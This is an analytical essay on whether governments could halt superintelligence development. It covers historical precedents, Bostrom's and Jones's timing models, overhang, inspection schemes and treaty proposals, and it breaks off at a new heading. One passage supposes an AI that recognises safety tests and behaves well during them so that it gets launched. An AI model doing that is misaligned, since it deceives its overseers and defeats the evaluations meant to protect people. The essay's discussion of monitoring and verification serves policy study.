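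The treaty had no inspectors, and a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. America has held back for more than fifty years, but for roughly twenty of those years its restraint had no effect on its main rival. Anyone who proposes to stop AI by asking governments for promises has to explain why this would not happen again.

Governments did much better at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There are nine today. By Maas's count, states started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

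Several pressures limited the spread of nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and inspectors check that members without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to make them. The United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany, which gave them less reason to want a bomb. It also threatened to withdraw support from South Korea and Taiwan if they built one. Only a few countries could supply reactors and the equipment for making bomb fuel. But India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea got the bomb, and a Pakistani engineer, Abdul Qadeer Khan, sold the technology to several other governments.

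The states that already had the bomb kept it. By the mid-1980s, the two superpowers had more than 60,000 warheads between them. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it offered in the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control and eventually give up its weapons. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites the lesson that rivals won't see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. A halt to superintelligence would have to restrain those in the lead, which the nuclear treaty has never done.

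### A fast plane that lost money

Supersonic airliners once seemed the obvious next step in air travel. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, and the following year Kennedy announced an American rival. People living under the test flights complained about sonic booms, scientists worried about the ozone layer, and the cost kept rising. Congress stopped funding the American plane in 1971. Two years later, the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land.

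Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but it failed mostly for commercial reasons. Only 14 of the aircraft entered airline service, all with the British and French national airlines. Flights over the Atlantic remained legal throughout, but hardly any other airline wanted to run them because Concorde used several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet.

The ban made Concorde's failure worse by ruling out routes such as New York to Los Angeles. Rules can make a weak business unworkable, and people may later forget that the rules contributed. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban, and companies are again trying to build supersonic airliners. But Concorde is poor evidence that governments could stop something profitable, because its business was already weak.

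### Bacteria nobody has built

The case most like superintelligence is mirror bacteria, which don't exist. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Antibodies and antibiotics might not work against it, and the viruses that attack bacteria might not recognise it, so it could spread through people, crops and wildlife, as Ireland (2026) explains in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*.

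The CNRS Le journal article *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes a warning about mirror biology that 38 scientists published in December 2024. Some of them had hoped to create mirror cells themselves. The European Union, the United States and China had all funded work towards such cells, some of it as recently as 2019. Ireland reports that no group is now known to be trying to create them.

Governments have begun to act on the warning. On 20 July 2026 the United States Government issued a policy that denies federal funding to especially dangerous biological research, including, under a footnote, the creation of mirror organisms. According to another footnote, stopping such research when it is privately funded would require a new law.

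The scientists held back because of an argument, before any disaster had happened. This is encouraging for people who want to stop superintelligence in the same way. But in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) think mirror life is still ten to thirty years away, so the scientists have given up little so far by keeping their promise.

It may also get harder to keep. Biologists study mirror molecules because drugs made from them could last longer, and other teams are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. Both kinds of work would help anyone who wanted to make a mirror bacterium. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* describes a debate in which one adviser argued for a few narrow red lines rather than a sweeping framework. Narrow limits would let the drug research continue, but they would leave people closer to being able to make a mirror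 bacterium.

### What made restraint possible

Four conditions recur in these cases, and the table compares them with AI.

| Condition | Where it mattered | How AI compares |
|---|---|---|
| People can picture the danger | Everyone had seen photographs of Hiroshima | Many people are worried, but most of them know AI as a useful tool |
| Few suppliers | Few countries could supply reactors or the means to make bomb fuel | A few companies design and make the best chips |
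| Outsiders can detect the work | Inspectors can find nuclear material, but nobody was checking Soviet germ laboratories | Large data centres are hard to hide, while research and copied software are easy to hide |
| Stopping costs little | Nobody had a large business in cloned babies or mirror bacteria | Stopping would cost companies and investors enormous sums |

The last row shows the biggest difference. Maas observes that states and companies found it easier to abandon a technology when development took a long time, the reward was uncertain and nothing they produced along the way was profitable. AI companies can sell each new model while they work on the next. A commenter on *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* similarly contrasts AI with nuclear power, arguing that a developer can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later. Politicians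 who want to restrict AI will therefore be asking voters and investors to give up something they already have.

Grace answers the argument from profit much as *On Inevitability* does, by arguing that a superintelligence that would probably kill its owner is not worth having. This persuades only people who accept the danger, and even they may expect to get rich from earlier models and leave building the superintelligence to somebody else.

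AI also has uses in nearly every field. A government can ban mirror bacteria without disrupting medical care, but the research that leads towards superintelligence also improves medical tools and coding assistants. Any limit on that research would have to block some useful work or risk taking effect too late.

Software is also much easier to copy than a bomb. When South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons, inspectors could account for the uranium. But if thieves copied a dangerous AI model, deleting the original would not remove their copy. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that once such models exist, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips capable of running them, which might be too difficult. It would be much easier never to train the models. A halt would therefore have to come early, when the danger is harder to prove.

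Until then, the similarities are strong. Training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of chips in data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and the best chips depend on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. The chip supply is at least as concentrated as the nuclear trade was in the 1960s. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that most leading development happens in the United States, so the US government could begin a short pause alone. This advantage won't last for ever, because training a model to a given level of ability takes less and less computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) warns that if that trend continued, even home computers would eventually become dangerous.

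Public opinion is more favourable to restraint than it was when Maas wrote in August 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. He thought public aversion, which had helped to stop other technologies, was weak or absent for AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. However, the campaigns against nuclear power had people who blocked building sites as well as support in polls, and blocking a site is much harder than answering a pollster.

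Like the biologists who warned about mirror life, many AI developers fear the technology they work on. Scientists have stopped work for such reasons before. In July 1974 a group of leading American biologists asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments that spliced genes from one organism into another, and as far as anyone knows, everybody complied. The following February, after a seven-month pause, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. They had no industry to protect yet, because Genentech, the first big company to make drugs by this method, was not founded until 1976. The leaders of AI companies, by contrast, would have to stop after investors had already paid for the data centres.

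## The argument that delay costs lives

A halt to AI development could harm the sick and the old as well as investors. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease or old age, and many who work on AI expect a superintelligence to find cures for both. If they are right, each year of delay means that some people die who would otherwise have lived long enough to be cured.

### "A form of murder"

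Marc Andreessen made this argument a moral accusation in his October 2023 manifesto. He wrote that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together, according to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). He argued that slowing AI "will cost lives", and Fortune (2023) quotes him as calling the preventable deaths "a form of murder".

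A government that bans a technology fails to help the sick and also stops others from helping them. But stopping a surgeon is like murder only if the operation endangers nobody else. If the operation might kill everyone in the hospital, stopping it could save lives.

Drug regulators often face this problem. In 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the government, kept asking for better evidence of safety. Doctors in other countries were already giving the drug to pregnant women, and about 10,000 children were born with severe defects. If thalidomide had been safe, Kelsey's delay would have kept a useful drug from Americans for no benefit, but she could not know whether it was safe without the evidence. Whether a delay causes more deaths than it prevents depends on how dangerous the product is and how much waiting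 can reduce the danger.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

*Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (Hunt and Yampolskiy, 2023) argues that there is "no hurry" to build superintelligence. Bostrom replies in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that someone who refuses to play Russian roulette goes home healthy, whereas everyone alive today will die anyway. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

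Suppose a person can expect *L*₀ more years of life without superintelligence, and *L*₁ years if it arrives and goes well. If it goes badly, which has probability *p*, everyone dies at once. Building it now gives an average of (1 − *p*)*L*₁ years, which is more than *L*₀ when

*p* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁.

Bostrom sets *L*₀ at 40 years, roughly the world's life expectancy minus its median age. For *L*₁ he assumes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 per cent of such people die each year, and at that constant rate people would live about 1,400 years on average. Building therefore raises life expectancy if the risk is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

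This argument compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but people could also build it later. At a risk of 90 per cent, building now gives an average of 140 years of life, compared with 40 if it is never built. But if ten years of research halved the risk to 45 per cent, and a tenth of the population died in the meantime, waiting would give an average of at least 0.9 × 0.55 × 1,400 = 693 years, so it would be much better than building at once.

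### When another year is worth waiting

Let *m* be the share of people who die each year and *d* the amount by which a year of research lowers the risk. Waiting a year is better than launching now if

(1 − *m*)(1 − *p* + *d*)*L*₁ > (1 − *p*)*L*₁.

When *m* is small, waiting is worthwhile only if *d* is more than about *m*(1 − *p*). With a death rate of 1 per cent and a risk of 20 per cent, the risk has to fall by more than 0.8 percentage points a year. Waiting is worthwhile if a year's research would cut the risk from 20 to 19 per cent, but not if it would cut it only to 19.5.

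*L*₁ has cancelled out, so its exact size hardly affects the timing as long as it is very large. A commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that a lifespan of a million years would have made an immediate launch best in nearly every case. Bostrom admitted he had picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily. But in his basic formula, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years with a lifespan of 1,400 years and 9.1 years with a lifespan of a million.

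The death rate matters much more. Bostrom uses 2.5 per cent a year because, if that risk stayed constant, people would live 40 more years on average. But real people are much more likely to die when they are old. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75 per cent of the world's population. The basic model therefore makes a short wait look more than three times as deadly as it would be.

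The table shows the best waiting times from that model. The last column applies the same formula with a death rate of 1 per cent, which is closer to what people now alive will face over the next two decades. The yearly falls in risk are relative, so a 10 per cent fall reduces a 20 per cent risk to 18 per cent.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 10% a year, death rate 1% |
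|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 6.8 months | No wait |
| 20% | No wait | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | 8.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 17.3 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 21.8 years |
| 95% | 31.4 years | 15.5 years | 4.8 years | 23.4 years |

(Bostrom's paper has 14.3 years where the table has 31.4. A commenter who recalculated the figures found the misprint.)

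A long wait is unnecessary if research reduces the risk very quickly, and often pointless if it does so very slowly. In Bostrom's model, if an 80 per cent risk falls by 1 per cent a year, the best wait is 14 years. The best wait becomes 76 years if people care 3 per cent less about each further year into the future, then 27 if life after superintelligence is also twice as good, and 32 if each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. Nobody knows the starting risk or how fast research would reduce it, so nobody can use the model to set a date.

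### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom doubts that the risk would fall at a steady rate. Until a superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once one does, they could test it directly and use its abilities to help make it safe. He expects very rapid progress on safety for some weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about a year, and then diminishing returns.

He therefore thinks the best time to pause is after developers have built the system but before they deploy it widely. In most of his scenarios this pause lasts from a few months to a few years, and in many it would also be better for developers to reach that point sooner than they otherwise would. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

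This advice requires developers to stop in time, with a dangerous machine already running. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its own lead, but he notes that any lead is now only a few months. The tests would also have to work. In his model, a system with an 80 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 80 per cent of the time. An AI that recognised the tests and behaved well during them would fail much less often, so people would launch it too early.

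### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs the danger mainly against wealth. He imagines AI that makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. People can use it for as long as they like, then switch it off and keep the wealth.

Jones assumes that a year of life is now worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. Another year of AI adds 10 per cent to consumption, at a 1 per cent risk of losing everything. That risk is worth taking until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. As people get richer, they value extra money less and staying alive more, so a year of life eventually becomes worth that much.

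How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly the satisfaction from extra consumption declines. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, they should run it for 40 years, which would make them about 55 times as rich but carry a one in three risk of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4 per cent.

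The acceptable risk rises sharply if AI also reduces death rates, because people are then risking years of life for the chance of more years, and extra years lose their appeal more slowly than extra money. This supports Bostrom's focus on medicine. But Jones assumes that AI is dangerous for as long as people use it, while Bostrom assumes that it is dangerous only once, at launch. Jones's 40 years is therefore a limit on how long to use AI, not an estimate of how long to wait for it. Houlden's summary and extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds the option of pausing to make AI safer. After correcting a programming error in 2025, Houlden found that some pauses are worthwhile.

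In a 2025 paper, Jones estimated that spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year on reducing the risk from AI would be justified under most of the assumptions he tried. If this spending made the risk fall faster, the delay could be shorter and fewer people would die during it.

### Whether the cures would come

The case for hurrying assumes that superintelligence would deliver these long lives. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* argues that enthusiasts rarely explain how greater intelligence would solve particular problems. Ageing is a hard case because the obvious way to test whether a treatment keeps people healthy for thirty years takes thirty years. A superintelligence might predict the result well enough to avoid most of that wait, but nobody knows whether it could. According to Bostrom, if superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 years people already expect, building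 it at once would be better than never building it only at a risk below 33 per cent.

He also assumes that everyone would get the treatment. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived to 1,400, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours. Medicines usually get cheaper, but people can die while they wait. Effective drug combinations for HIV arrived in 1996 at more than $10,000 a year per patient. An Indian company offered them for $350 in 2001, and millions of Africans died of AIDS in between.

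Weaker AI might also supply many of the cures. Replying to Andreessen, another article in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. A halt to superintelligence could largely spare programs that design drugs or read scans. If such programs cut the annual death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, waiting would be worthwhile with a 20 per cent risk from superintelligence, as long as that risk fell by more than 0.4 percentage points a year.

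Bostrom accepts this point. If people became confident that medicine would soon slow ageing by 90 per cent, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence. Commenters objected that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. He replied that research on ageing has progressed slowly, and that if weaker AI might speed it up, that is another reason to pause as late as possible.

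### The people who would come later

Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive. If future generations count too, extinction is far worse, while a delay does them very little harm. If the future is long enough, the deaths during a wait hardly affect the total, and the main danger in waiting is that something else, such as an engineered plague, destroys humanity first. If the yearly chance of that is *b* and the current risk from AI is *p*, waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk from AI falls by more than about *b*(1 − *p*) a year.

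With *b* at 0.1 per cent and a 20 per cent risk from AI, the required fall is only 0.08 percentage points a year. If the AI risk fell by a tenth each year, the best wait would be about 29 years, when the risk would be just under 1 per cent. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) uses similar reasoning and finds that a risk of a few per cent could be worth taking for humanity as a whole. McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) also concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk when AI is a large part of it, and to increase it otherwise.

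The answer changes even if people value the future much less than that. One commenter calculated that if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations, the wait in Bostrom's basic model would grow from 8 months to 11 years, given a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year. People could still expect to live about 1,000 years each.

Some philosophers would leave future people out of the calculation. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, asks whether any particular person could object to an act out of self-interest, and someone who never exists can't object. But people now alive may want humanity to continue. Jan Kulveit criticised Bostrom for leaving out such wishes. Bostrom replied that people also want their parents to live, which is a reason to hurry, but he left for later work the wish that the world not end.

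Bostrom also said he would not argue that only living people count. In a 2003 paper he had shown that very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says he thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing the calculation that favours haste and postponing the other. Philosophers normally work out what follows from one moral view, but policymakers may remember the 97 per cent without the assumption behind it.

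### Who is on the operating table

A heart patient risks only their own life, but launching a superintelligence would risk everyone's, and people would have very different reasons to agree. About 5 per cent of 80-year-olds in rich countries die each year. At a 20 per cent risk from AI, waiting benefits them only if the risk falls by more than about 4 percentage points a year. A healthy 20-year-old benefits if it falls by just 0.06 points a year. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, including the old and the sick, favours an earlier launch.

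An average also leaves out how the benefits and deaths are distributed. A commenter pointed out that the go-or-never calculation treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies the same as killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent can live 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the certain killing monstrous, and the gamble is arguably worse, since it would probably leave no survivors. Bostrom replied that calling a 97 per cent risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading, though his own table of such figures is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that his later models include more of what matters.

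Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, since requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban. In the online discussion, Bostrom answered a similar criticism by saying that someone can work out the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of the paper, but not of a company that used the paper to justify a launch. Most Americans in the polling mentioned earlier wanted proof of safety first, so a company that launched at a 20 per cent risk would be imposing that risk on many people who had refused it.

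## The argument that a halt would be dangerous or could not be enforced

Governments could stop any company from taking that gamble, but OpenAI's leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever warned in *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) that stopping superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". They gave this as one of two reasons for building it. The other was that they expected it to make the world much better.

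### Five reasons

They supported the warning with five claims: the benefits of superintelligence are enormous, building it gets cheaper every year, the number of builders is growing fast, it is part of the "technological path we are on", and stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", which might not work.

Most of these are reasons a halt would be difficult. Large benefits tempt people to cheat. A halt would also delay those benefits, and people who might die waiting for cures would lose the most. Falling costs and new builders make a halt harder to enforce each year, but that is as much a reason to act soon as not to act. The remark about the technological path adds only a forecast that people will go on wanting to build superintelligence.

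Only the surveillance claim is about a danger that a halt would create. The growing number of builders could also become a danger if the careful ones stopped and the rest continued.

The claim about cost now looks stronger than the one about builders, because only a few companies are close to the lead but a single training run can be surprisingly small. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and often far fewer. A hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 model, could do 10²⁶ calculations in about a month.

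The 2023 statement also calls for many of the measures that a halt would need. It proposes that an international authority inspect any AI project above a certain size, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities. It says that tracking computing power and energy use "could go a long way", and suggests that developers might agree to limit how much AI improves each year.

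The surveillance that OpenAI's leaders warned a halt would require is much like the surveillance they proposed for enforcing a yearly limit on AI improvement. A halt is the same as a limit of zero, and inspectors who could tell whether a company had exceeded a limit could usually also tell whether it had broken a ban. Companies would have a stronger motive to break a ban, though, since a yearly limit would still give them better products to sell.

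### Overhang

*Overhang* is unused computing power or knowledge that builds up during a halt. Suppose governments ban large training runs for four years while factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods. When the ban ends, a company could train a model far more capable than any before it, and people would have had no intermediate versions to learn from.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Altman published in February 2023, argues that society can adapt better to a gradual transition than to a sudden one. In a footnote, Altman wrote that many at the company thought it safest for AGI to come early and progress slowly afterwards, partly because there would be "less of a compute overhang".

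How much builds up depends on what the halt covers. Suppose the world's supply of AI chips doubles every year, and every eight months better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for language models.

| What governments stop for four years | Growth in chips | Gain from better methods | Possible jump at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 16 times | 64 times | 1,024 times |
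| Training runs and chip production | None | 64 times | 64 times |
| Training runs and research | 16 times | None | 16 times |
| All three | None | None | None |

The first row probably overstates the jump, because researchers find many better methods through large experiments, which the ban would stop. Companies would also buy fewer chips if they could use them only to run existing models. Even so, the overhang could be large. A six-month pause, which an open letter demanded in March 2023, would allow a jump of only about 2.4 times on the same assumptions.

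The 1,024-fold growth would also have happened without a halt, so the halt would not make AI more capable on any date. The danger is that four years of progress would arrive at once. Governments could avoid this by raising the limit in steps. If they let training runs grow tenfold each year, developers would take about three years to use up a thousandfold overhang, and people could test each generation of models before the next one arrived.

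Overhang is therefore most dangerous when a halt covers only training and then collapses, or ends on a fixed date whether or not anyone is ready. Limits on chips would reduce the overhang. Altman has not always acted as if he feared overhang. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that he was seeking up to $7 trillion, largely to expand chip production, which would make the jump after any later pause bigger.

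A separate objection, from OpenAI's 2023 plan, is that the company's best safety research had come from working with its most capable models. A halt would keep researchers from studying stronger ones, but they still have plenty to learn from the models they already have. Britain's AI Security Institute says current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

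### Two plans for stopping

The most detailed proposal for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that Yudkowsky co-founded. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers think training GPT-4 took. Developers would have to report runs above 10²². People could keep using existing AI.

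The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to check. It would track new chips but would not close the factories, which roughly matches the third row of the table. A sixteenfold jump could still build up, but inspectors would be watching the data centres involved.

The AI Futures Project's plan in *AI 2040* allows much more development. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but a deal between the American and Chinese governments delays it by ten years. Companies in several countries increase the power of their models slowly and together, which uses up the overhang as it forms.

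In *AI 2040*, average wealth also rises about 200-fold in the 2030s, during the delay, despite severe limits on AI progress and robot production. Nobody should rely on that figure, which is a forecast within a scenario, but it counters the claim that a slowdown must give up most of AI's benefits.

MIRI's plan would ban dangerous research, while the plan from AI Futures Project members would have all research published, so that each country could see what the others were doing. Publication makes it harder for a company to get ahead secretly, but it also gives any hidden laboratory access to the world's best ideas. A ban would deny such a laboratory those ideas, but would require governments to find out what scientists are working on.

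### Who would be left in front

A halt that bound only careful developers would leave the others in the lead. Amodei has made this objection for years, and it is a good objection to a company or country stopping alone. It is much weaker against a treaty that includes both the United States and China, which together have nearly all the leading developers.

Countries that refused to join could still undermine a halt. Under MIRI's draft, members would deny them chips and could go on to sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force. The use of force may be the most serious danger of a halt, because a government that bombed another country's data centre to prevent a catastrophe could start a war, perhaps over a harmless project. The risk would be smaller if the coalition acted while outsiders still depended on its members for chips, because it could then usually stop a project by refusing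 to sell them.

A treaty might also collapse after several years, and under the *AI 2040* plan many more companies would by then be in a position to race. If countries were able to wreck each other's computing centres, the threat could deter them from breaking the treaty, but a frightened government could also attack on a false alarm.

Tóth Csaba, a reader of the plan, doubts that American politics would allow it. In a comment on the AI Futures Project announcement, he argues that a government worried enough to make a deal with China over superintelligence would take over the companies rather than leave the technology in private hands. A takeover need not prevent a treaty, and inspectors might find one government project easier to watch than several companies. But it would end the wide distribution of power that the plan is meant to produce.

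### What inspectors would count

To enforce a halt, inspectors would have to watch the things that developers can't do without.

| What they would watch | How they could check it | What might escape |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Record each one as it leaves the factory and follow its sales | Chips sold before the records began, and smuggled ones |
| Data centres | Satellite pictures, electricity use and visits | Small sites, and sites on military bases |
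| Training runs | Have operators keep records, then repeat a random part | Training that looks like ordinary use |
| Research | Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Ideas that a few people keep to themselves |

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, described a way for inspectors to check how a company had trained a model. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was training. The company would give inspectors a record of the training, and they would repeat a short stretch of it on their own machines to see whether they got the same fingerprint. They could do this without reading anybody's conversations with a chatbot.

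This works best for the kind of training in which a model learns to predict text, because thousands of closely connected chips work on it together for weeks. It is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, because using chips to generate practice answers looks much like using them to generate answers for customers.

Under MIRI's draft, anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep the chips at a registered, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost around half a million dollars in 2025, so the rule would affect many university laboratories and small firms but few people at home. At typical efficiency, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ calculations, while 1,000 could reach it in a month.

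Inspecting data centres is in some ways less intrusive than nuclear inspection, because they contain no radioactive material that inspectors must guard and their owners can carry on with most of their business. But far more organisations would have to let inspectors in, since AI chips have thousands of ordinary uses and hardly anyone outside the nuclear industry has plutonium.

The ban on research would be the most intrusive part of a halt, and it has few successful precedents. American law treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. A ban on AI research would have to cover a much larger field, in which dangerous ideas often have ordinary uses too,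 such as making translation programs cheaper.

### Secret projects

Suppose the world has 10 million AI chips as powerful as the H100, and inspectors can account for 99 per cent of them. The missing 100,000 could train a model as large as most of 2026's Claude models in about a month. If only 10,000 chips were hidden, they could do it in ten months, using about as much electricity as a large factory.

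Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. The IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms of plutonium is enough for a first bomb. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8 tonnes a year, so a measuring error of 1 per cent would be 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Besides weighing the material, inspectors therefore use cameras and seals, and look for signs that someone has moved it.

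Inspectors could combine several methods to find a secret AI project. The project would need chips, power, engineers and an explanation for why those engineers had stopped publishing, and a single defector could reveal it. Building superintelligence probably requires many new experiments as well as a final training run, so a hidden site would progress much more slowly than today's companies, at least until it had an AI that could do the research faster.

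McCandlish's disclosure counts heavily against rules that cover only very large runs. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report training above 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. Checking only released models would miss others. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's charts show three internal models, from August, September and November, that the company had not made public.

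If better methods keep halving the computing power needed to train a given model, inspectors will have to look for ever smaller projects. At one halving every eight months, after about six years 16 H100s could match today's 10²⁶-operation training run in a year, and MIRI's limit on chips would be too high. A halt that did not restrict research would therefore need more surveillance every year. Monitoring scientists early on could reduce the need to monitor everybody later.

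### A world authority that becomes a tyranny

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom imagined a technology that would let almost anyone destroy civilisation with easily available materials. To stop anyone from doing so, a government might watch everybody by making each person wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while software scanned for suspicious behaviour. He recognised that such a system could make tyranny much worse.

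Inspectors don't need freedom tags to find a data centre that uses as much power as a city. As long as dangerous AI takes thousands of specialised chips, they can monitor the chips and leave nearly everyone alone. But if a halt lasted a few decades, dangerous AI might no longer require so many specialised chips, particularly if research continued. Supporters of a long halt therefore have to say what would happen then.

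An inspectorate also has far less power than a world government. The IAEA has no army and cannot arrest anyone. It reports what it finds to its member states and the UN Security Council, and they decide what to do. An agency that only counted chips could become corrupt or help a powerful member spy on rivals, but it would have little means of ruling the world.

Ball raised a harder version of the objection in 2025, before he joined OpenAI. He was replying to the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published that October. The Statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. Its signatories ranged from Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

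Ball argued that someone would have to do the research that showed superintelligence was safe. He expected that governments, which also have armies and police, would give that work to an institution they controlled, and that this institution would then have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in history.

The Statement is about thirty words long and doesn't specify who would do this research. MIRI's draft includes no joint project to build superintelligence, which avoids the monopoly Ball describes while the halt lasts but leaves open who may build superintelligence afterwards. *AI 2040* comes closest to an answer, with many companies in several countries approaching superintelligence together and doing their research in public.

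The risk of tyranny also exists without a halt. The AI Futures Project expects a handful of people to control even aligned superintelligences at first. Someone who opposes a halt for fear of concentrated power has to show that a treaty among governments would concentrate power more than building superintelligence would.

### What OpenAI proposed in November 2026

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on "common limits" based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They would promise not to pass each limit until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI. One example he gave of such progress was finding a successor to the programs that now monitor models by reading their written reasoning.

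Eight days later, Altman and Brockman proposed that limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people should loosen only as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that developers should have to show they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They also argued that even a well-behaved AI may be beyond human control if it is "vastly beyond our understanding" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

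Constantin points out that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one did not. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called OpenAI's principles a "fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked Altman, the head of one of the biggest AI companies, for worrying about the speed of AI as if somebody else were responsible for it.

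Perplexity is also an awkward measure for a limit because it depends on how a model splits text into chunks, called tokens. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (David Manheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each give the right next word a probability of one in sixteen. If one reads the word as a single token, its perplexity is 16. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. The models predict equally well, but the second looks much closer to the limit. Measuring perplexity per letter or per word would solve this.

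A harder problem is that perplexity describes a model before the reinforcement learning stage. A company could stay under the limit and still make its models far more capable by extending that stage. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing his company's scores. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he welcomed the idea of shared measures but warned that this one had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

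### Anthropic's law and Britain's compact

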